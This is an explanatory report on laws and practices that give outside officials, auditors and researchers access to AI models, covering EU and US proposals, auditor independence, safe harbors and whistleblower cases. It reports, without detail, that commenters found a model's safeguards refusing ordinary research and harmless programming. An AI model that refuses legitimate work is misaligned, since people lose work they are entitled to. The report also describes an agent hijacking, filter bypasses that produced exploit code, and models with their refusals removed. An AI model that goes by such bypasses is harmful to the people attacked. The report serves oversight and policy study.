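An access mandate is a law that requires a developer to let officials, auditors or researchers examine its model or its records. The inspector chooses what to investigate, whereas under a disclosure mandate such as SB 53 the developer decides what to measure and writes up the results. For example, a company could truthfully report that its hiring model treats men and women alike. An inspector could compare ethnic groups instead, using CVs the company had never seen, and could read the internal tests that the company left out of its report.

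Few laws give officials or auditors a right of access to AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating the most advanced models, but it is about getting companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act goes further.

### From a request to a fine in the EU

The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Suppose a company releases a model in Europe and reports that it is poor at hacking, but outside experts suspect that it could break into hospital networks. The case is invented, but the steps come from the Act:

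1. A scientific panel of independent experts sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" that explains the suspected risk. The Office can also act without an alert.
2. The Commission asks the company for documents, such as its internal test results. The request has to give a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.
3. If the documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
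4. The Commission demands access to the model, through an API or by other technical means, including source code.
5. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. It can also make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
6. The Commission can fine the company for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. It must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

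Under the EU's AI Act, refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's other rules. If the fine for refusing were lower, a company with something to hide would do better to keep inspectors out. Even so, a company might prefer the fine to what an inspection would reveal. The EU's law on online platforms therefore lets the European Commission search a company's premises and add a penalty for each day it refuses access. The AI Act gives the Commission neither power over developers of general-purpose models.

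The Act mentions source code but not weights, activations or gradients. The phrase "other technical means" is probably broad enough to include them, but a company could dispute that, and the courts haven't had to decide. The Commission can inspect a model only if there is a gap in the company's documents or a systemic risk to investigate, so a suspicion of ordinary bias might not be enough for a full evaluation if the documents are complete.

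These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Four months later, no evaluation or fine under them appears to have become public. That is weak evidence about how active the AI Office has been, because it can privately ask companies for documents and hold talks with them.

The public may not learn much from a completed evaluation either. Officials must protect the trade secrets they see, and the Act doesn't expressly require them to publish what they find. The Act gives independent researchers no right of their own to examine a model. The researcher with the CVs could alert the AI Office or hope to be appointed as one of its experts, but couldn't demand access from the developer.

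### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice provides a second means of access. Its safety chapter requires a signatory whose model poses systemic risk to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing its own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they receive.

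A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable, since few groups can test for biological or cyber risks. But the company writes the call and judges who is qualified. If it offers too little time or unattractive terms, it may find nobody, and the AI Office would have to notice that the search wasn't serious.

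After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train models on the evaluators' questions without permission, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. This last rule is better for readers than the terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, which allow the companies to permanently remove evidence from embedded evaluators' reports. However, evaluators are still expected under the Code to follow the company's disclosure procedure.

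Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign still select their own evaluators, so the Code is a weaker access mandate than the Commission's own power to test a model. An evaluator that a company rejects has no right of appeal.

### A precedent from social media

The EU has given outside researchers a stronger right to study online platforms. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give "vetted researchers" internal data for research on systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children's health, and on how well the companies handle those risks.

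To qualify, a researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose the project's funding. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. These conditions suit universities, but journalists and people working alone would generally fail the requirement to belong to a research organization.

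A regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, not the platform itself, decides who gets access. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide on an application. If it approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would create significant weaknesses in the service's security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform also has to suggest an alternative, such as different data or another way of providing it. The regulator rules on the request within another 15 days. When OpenMined's researchers studied Dailymotion, by contrast, the company could have stopped them for any reason.

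Researchers had to wait more than two years to apply for internal data under the DSA. Its rules began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the Commission's detailed rules for these applications didn't come into force until October 29, 2025. An AI company might replace its model two or three times in that period. Even with the rules in place, a wait of 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, could leave a study of a particular model out of date before it began.

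Platforms also resisted a simpler duty to let researchers collect publicly available data, such as public posts. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. If companies resist sharing public posts, they will probably resist sharing the activations of their best model even more. The trade-secret objection will also be stronger for AI developers, because a model's internals reveal much more about how the product works than a list of recommended videos does.

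The DSA's procedure would still be a good model for AI. An independent official would decide whether a question should be answered, and the developer could dispute only how to answer it safely. The developer would have to offer an alternative instead of refusing, which could be a supervised room or remote execution.

### Government testers without legal powers

Britain and the United States instead asked companies for access. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, around the time of a summit at which leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet given the institute this access.

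The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

This cooperation has made products safer. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have a clear interest in inviting such testers, because customers would be angry if criminals found the flaws first.

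A voluntary agreement is harder to keep when a finding should delay a profitable release. Neither institute can insist on seeing a model or stop a company from selling it. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress, describes another voluntary arrangement, a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review.

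CAISI's future is not entirely secure, because no law specifically establishes it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding. That would make it harder for a later president to close the center, but it would not by itself give the center a legal right to examine companies' models.

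### Three proposals in Congress

Pressure for such a right grew after the summer's incidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, said the companies' voluntary transparency was a step forward but went "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

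By early December, members of Congress had produced three serious proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who would do the inspecting.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
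|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders to halt |
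| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Three House members from each party sponsored the July version, which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license and oversee the verification organizations. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

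The July version would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most advanced models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, still considered the bill unusually promising. Trahan has since dropped the override, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could check whether a company follows its own framework but might have no outside standard for judging the framework itself.

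Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug makers must before selling a new drug. The senator's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promises "much-needed oversight" of the most dangerous AI development. A licensing system puts the burden of acting on the developer, whose model stays off the market until someone has cleared it, whereas under the EU's AI Act officials have to build a case against a model that is already on sale. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

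The SAFE AI Act would give the government the deepest access. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The tests would cover models like the unreleased one that produced most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. The EU's powers may not reach such models.

Models would also have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Inspectors would need to see training plans and computing records to enforce such a limit, because tests of a finished model would not show whether people had supervised its development.

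This draft also sets out the clearest consequences. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy, the only Republican backing any of the three current versions, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

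Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. During those 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would have few inspectors to identify which models to halt, and would depend mainly on what companies chose to reveal.

### Public or private inspectors

Auditing by public officials and by private auditors both have precedents in other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries from aviation to medical software. In aviation, public officials help design the checks, collect evidence and judge it. For devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees the auditors.

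Public bodies tended to be more involved where the information was sensitive, the checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Advanced AI has all of these features, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could do black-box tests and check a company's security and management, under public oversight.

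The study describes how governments have divided the work, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure which division catches the most faults. They assume that a system works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. The pattern is still a reasonable starting point, because officials already have rules for handling secrets and don't depend on the company for future business.

The usual argument against public inspectors is that the government can't hire enough good ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed framework for regulating AI, warns that a required test before release works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every model. But it adds that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing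 industry from nothing.

A rough calculation supports this for model tests alone. If five companies each released four major models a year, and each model took ten people 20 business days to test, the testing would take 4,000 working days a year, or about 18 full-time staff. Inspecting the companies' security, training and internal use of models would take many more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, which they compare with nuclear safety and the life sciences, though they call their estimates rough.

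*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports private verifiers, argues that funding CAISI to run the tests isn't enough "because the tests don't exist yet". Nobody can say how much testing would show that a model is safe. Licensing private verifiers would draw money and talent into working that out, and groups such as METR and Apollo Research would no longer have to depend on the access they can negotiate.

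This is a good reason to fund research into testing, but a less convincing reason to let private firms decide whether a model passes. Clients gain little by shopping around when a test is well established, because every competent firm should get the same result. But when experts disagree about what counts as passing, a firm can attract clients by choosing the respectable method that is easiest to pass. A government could pay many groups to invent tests and still decide for itself whether a model passes.

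### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence readers can place in an audit's findings. They are separate from the levels AL1 to AL3, which grade an evaluator's access to a model.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware, security and how it makes decisions about safety. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusions.

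Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best practice anyone had achieved as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. METR's later work inside Anthropic arguably moved in that direction, since it used internal data about staff, computing and research.

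AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet possible because auditors can't reliably confirm that a company has shown them every relevant model and record. An auditor who finds no deception therefore can't rule it out. Researchers are developing proofs and secure enclaves that might eventually help.

The proposal also deals with audits that go out of date. An audit report would list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions would automatically lapse if one of those assumptions stopped being true. For example, a finding that a filter blocks most requests for help with cyberattacks would lapse when the company replaced the filter. Automated checks would monitor for such changes between full audits. This system is more useful than a yearly certificate because a company can change its model many times in a year.

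Labels like these can mislead readers who take a higher number to mean a safer company. An AAL-2 auditor could conclude with fairly high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Outsiders would also need to police the levels, since an auditor could exaggerate how much it had checked. Several of the paper's many contributors work for AVERI, METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would have much more work under the proposed system. That is a reason for somebody else to set the standards, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

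### Who chooses and pays the auditor

On December 3, 2026, the White House's AI task force and the signatories of its September accord agreed that six American companies would hire external safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline.

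Each company will therefore pick its own auditor from an unlicensed field in less than four weeks. It could give a demanding group full access or hire a friendly consultancy with a short checklist, and either choice would meet the deadline.

Financial auditing shows the danger of conflicts of interest. Companies normally pay the firms that audit their accounts, and before 2002 those firms could also sell them large amounts of consulting. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both incomes at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts.

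Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, hires and pays the auditor. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its standards.

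These rules reduced the conflict of interest without removing it, because the client still pays. The PCAOB found that in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in at least one respect. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. But the figures show that even a mature profession with agreed accounting rules needs someone to check its work, and AI auditors have no agreed rules yet.

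The EU also kept the client-pays model for large online platforms, which must be audited every year by an independent firm they choose and pay. The firm can't have sold the platform other services on related matters in the previous 12 months, can't work for it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

Stein and colleagues cite an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat as evidence that independence affects the quality of audits. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Later, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

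Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Chimney smoke is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. Still, the experiment is the best available evidence that changing who selects and pays auditors can change both what they report and what companies do.

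A similar system for AI would be fairly simple. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would assign each of them an auditor from a list of licensed firms. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. In the meantime, they recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want people who move between AI companies and auditors to wait before working on audits involving their former employer.

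They propose to leave accreditation to the evaluation community, with different certificates for different specialties. An "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB would oversee this system and could withdraw a firm's accreditation. The government would approve its standards so that the profession could not simply write its own rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a government official would instead license verifiers directly.

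The shortage of auditors makes all of this harder. Random assignment works only when several firms can do the job competently, and only a handful of groups have ever tested an unreleased frontier model. Many of the people who know how to do this testing have worked at one of the companies they would audit, or have friends there. A strict waiting period would exclude some of the best auditors in the first years, when the regulator would need them most.

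## Protection for uninvited researchers and for employees who speak out

Good auditors are scarce, but researchers, journalists and artists also find faults in AI models by testing them without an invitation. They can test an open-weight model once they download it, but to test a closed model they need an account that the developer can cancel, and its terms may forbid the test. They would be more secure with a safe harbor, which is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Employees need a different kind of protection, because they risk their jobs when they report what they know.

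### How companies' terms deter testing

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI developers. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited tests for most sensitive flaws, such as tests of whether a model can be tricked into writing hate speech. These terms are meant to stop misuse, but a researcher who tests for hate speech has to use much the same prompts as someone who wants to produce it.

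OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It repeatedly cut off access for an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized films and other works, and gave no warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and some companies also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

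Researchers also risk being sued. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. But an account ban is the more immediate threat, because a company can impose one without going to court. A ban also stops the researcher's other projects that use the same account.

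Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder tests, delayed their work or shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up. Many tested Meta's Llama models instead, because nobody can ban researchers from using a model stored on their own computer.

### Two safe harbors

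Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their tests as authorized and waive any terms that forbade them. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, and it would offer an appeal and restore accounts suspended by mistake. It also couldn't restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

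In return, researchers would avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data. They would report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a company's filters suspended the researcher with the CVs for producing hundreds of prejudiced verdicts, the researcher could show the study plan to a reviewer and get the account back.

A legal safe harbor protects researchers based on how they behave, so they don't need approval before they start. That makes it the closest substitute for the freedom that open weights provide. It is much less useful if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed in 2024.

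The technical safe harbor is harder to run, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers and give them access keys, with each institution responsible for misuse of its keys. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies could undermine this by choosing only a few partners or excluding their critics. Companies also can't promise immunity from prosecution. Some images are illegal to generate for any purpose, so researchers who test for them need governments to grant that immunity.

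### Reporting flaws, and what has changed since

A safe harbor protects the person who finds a flaw but doesn't ensure that the right people hear about it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system to address this. Researchers would use a standard form, so that a company could reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. Companies would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not just security holes, and protect the people who sent them. A shared service would pass reports to everyone affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. For the biased hiring model, that could include employers and the makers of screening software as well as the developer. The system would spread information faster but wouldn't force anyone to fix the flaw.

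Companies and governments have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the paper still described its scope as unclear. In 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for attacks that reliably defeat its safeguards. Such rewards encourage outsiders to look for faults the company already worries about.

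The EU's Code of Practice goes further by committing signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators who test their riskiest models after release, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. This covers both legal and technical safe harbor, but only for evaluators the company has admitted.

American officials have done less. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected a request to exempt research on AI bias and similar problems from section 1201 of the DMCA. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from causes other than section 1201, such as companies' terms and account bans. That advice was fair, but the decision left those bans in place.

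### Programs for researchers the company selects

Four of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues examined ran programs giving selected researchers credits or deeper access. The companies chose the researchers themselves and often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Under the EU's rules for large online platforms, a regulator makes this choice, but the EU's AI Act has no equivalent provision.

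The credits can also be small. OpenAI's program has offered up to $1,000 per application, which is plenty for testing a few thousand pairs of CVs but not enough for a large study of rare behavior.

Other programs relax a model's safeguards for approved users. Organizations that do security work can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. These programs suit established organizations in fields the companies have chosen, so a journalist or a sociologist who studies hiring would have trouble qualifying.

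### Equal access for outside safety researchers

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that outside safety researchers should be able to use models as good as those that AI companies' own staff use. It lists five causes of the current gap, starting with the most serious:

- companies never release some models
- they use others internally for months before release
- public versions have safeguards that block some legitimate work
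- outsiders face higher prices and usage limits
- outsiders often can't fine-tune a model for their own tasks.

The argument depends on how much AI speeds up research. In one forecast the essay uses, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while the model from three months earlier makes it twice as fast, so a three-month delay gives insiders an advantage of 1.4 to 1. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and 9, and the same delay gives insiders an advantage of more than 9 to 1. Outsiders might then be unable to keep up with the work they are supposed to check.

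These numbers are speculative, and the essay says they probably overstate the gap because outsiders' work will benefit less from AI than software research will. But if progress accelerates, a fixed delay will still put outsiders further behind.

Companies have reason to object, because more users mean more chances for misuse and theft, and a fine-tuning service could reveal trade secrets. One reply in the discussion below the essay is that companies will need defenses against their own employees anyway, so giving access to only a fifth as many outsiders as employees needn't raise the risk much. But the risk also depends on how secure those outsiders are, and the theft and accidental exposure at METR suggest that small organizations can be easier targets.

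Commenters also disputed the essay's view that safeguards weren't yet a serious obstacle. One said safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI, and another said Fable often refused to help with ordinary strategy research. Someone at METR wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research, but didn't say whether METR had a way around them. Some participants defended such silence, since special access attracts hackers and prompts other groups to ask for the same. However, readers can't judge an evaluator's findings without knowing what access it had.

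Equal access to a finished model would also not be enough for an audit, because using a model to write code is different from studying it. The essay's long list of possible beneficiaries consists mostly of organizations already working on AI safety and related causes. Companies choosing from such a list could still leave out their critics.

### What employees know

An engineer may know that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that a manager cut a worrying result from a report. Nobody could learn either fact from the model's weights, and an auditor would have to know what to ask for.

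Contracts can keep employees quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote in an open letter that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes or other violations, but that many of the dangers they feared from AI weren't illegal.

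California's SB 53 partly fixes this. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Some employees can also report a danger that breaks no law.

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties. In June 2026, he and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither had become law by late August.

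| | SB 53 and California labor law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | All employees who report a breach of law; only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents if no law was broken | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of law; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
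| Who can receive the report | Government authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages, including legal fees |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many serious dangers. A danger counts only if it reaches the law's threshold for casualties or damage and comes from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is. An employee would struggle to show in advance that a risk met this definition. The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and Sayidali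 and colleagues consider its standard better suited to uncertain risks.

It is also unclear who counts as responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could include only a small team, or most safety staff and perhaps everyone in information security. The law excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. According to the California Assembly, a late amendment removed them from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the narrower eligibility.

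SB 53 does give employees some practical help. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform the board every quarter. The National Law Review notes that companies also can't use contracts to stop employees from making protected reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have fired them anyway.

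That last rule matters because the reason for a dismissal is often disputed. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June 2026, claiming it fired him for repeatedly warning about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok. A lawsuit like this is a more serious threat than a $10,000 fine, which won't deter a company with over $500 million in revenue.

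### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

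OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but didn't give details or link the dismissals to METR. It denied firing the three for warning about AI's dangers, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

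The three researchers gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. They write that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

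Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing the alleged violations, and both accounts could be partly true. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, so Korbak could have broken a rule while doing what he and his colleagues considered normal. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, but staff who help evaluators need to know beforehand what they may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify this.

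They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. But OpenAI still included METR in its November pilot and published a protocol covering assessors' discussions with employees. The protocol may make the rules clearer, but employees may still be reluctant to speak freely after seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill would clearly protect an employee who took a warning to METR. Both protect reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but METR is an outside evaluator. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the Senate bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. A narrower change would protect reports to approved evaluators who have agreed to keep secrets. Those evaluators would need protection too, because SB 53 does not stop a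 company from retaliating against an evaluator who takes the warning to the government.

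## What is given up in exchange for scrutiny

When a researcher or an employee reports a dangerous fault, the developer of a closed model can usually fix it for every user at once, because all requests pass through its servers. It can also look for people exploiting the fault, ban them or withdraw the model, and a court knows which company to hold responsible. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. Closed developers can keep it while outsiders examine them, but they then have to disclose some secrets, risk lawsuits and do more paperwork.

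### One kind of fault in two models

In June and July 2026, testers found that two new models, one closed and one open-weight, would help with hacking when they shouldn't.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model, on June 9 with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the filters, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

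Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. But the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI (2026) finished testing the model on July 8 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai could strengthen the safeguards on its own service or in its next model, but not in the copies that people had been downloading for three weeks. CAISI adds that people who run their own copy can get around the safeguards however strong they are. They may also find a copy that someone else has already modified. A version of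 another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, is publicly available with its refusals removed. It turned down 1 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 98 for the original, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*.

Z.ai could publish a corrected version, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* explains why this works less well for models than for software. People install software patches to protect themselves, but an attacker using a flawed model harms other people, so he keeps the old copy. The patch may also fail, since quick repairs such as further training sometimes only hide the fault. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but expensive.

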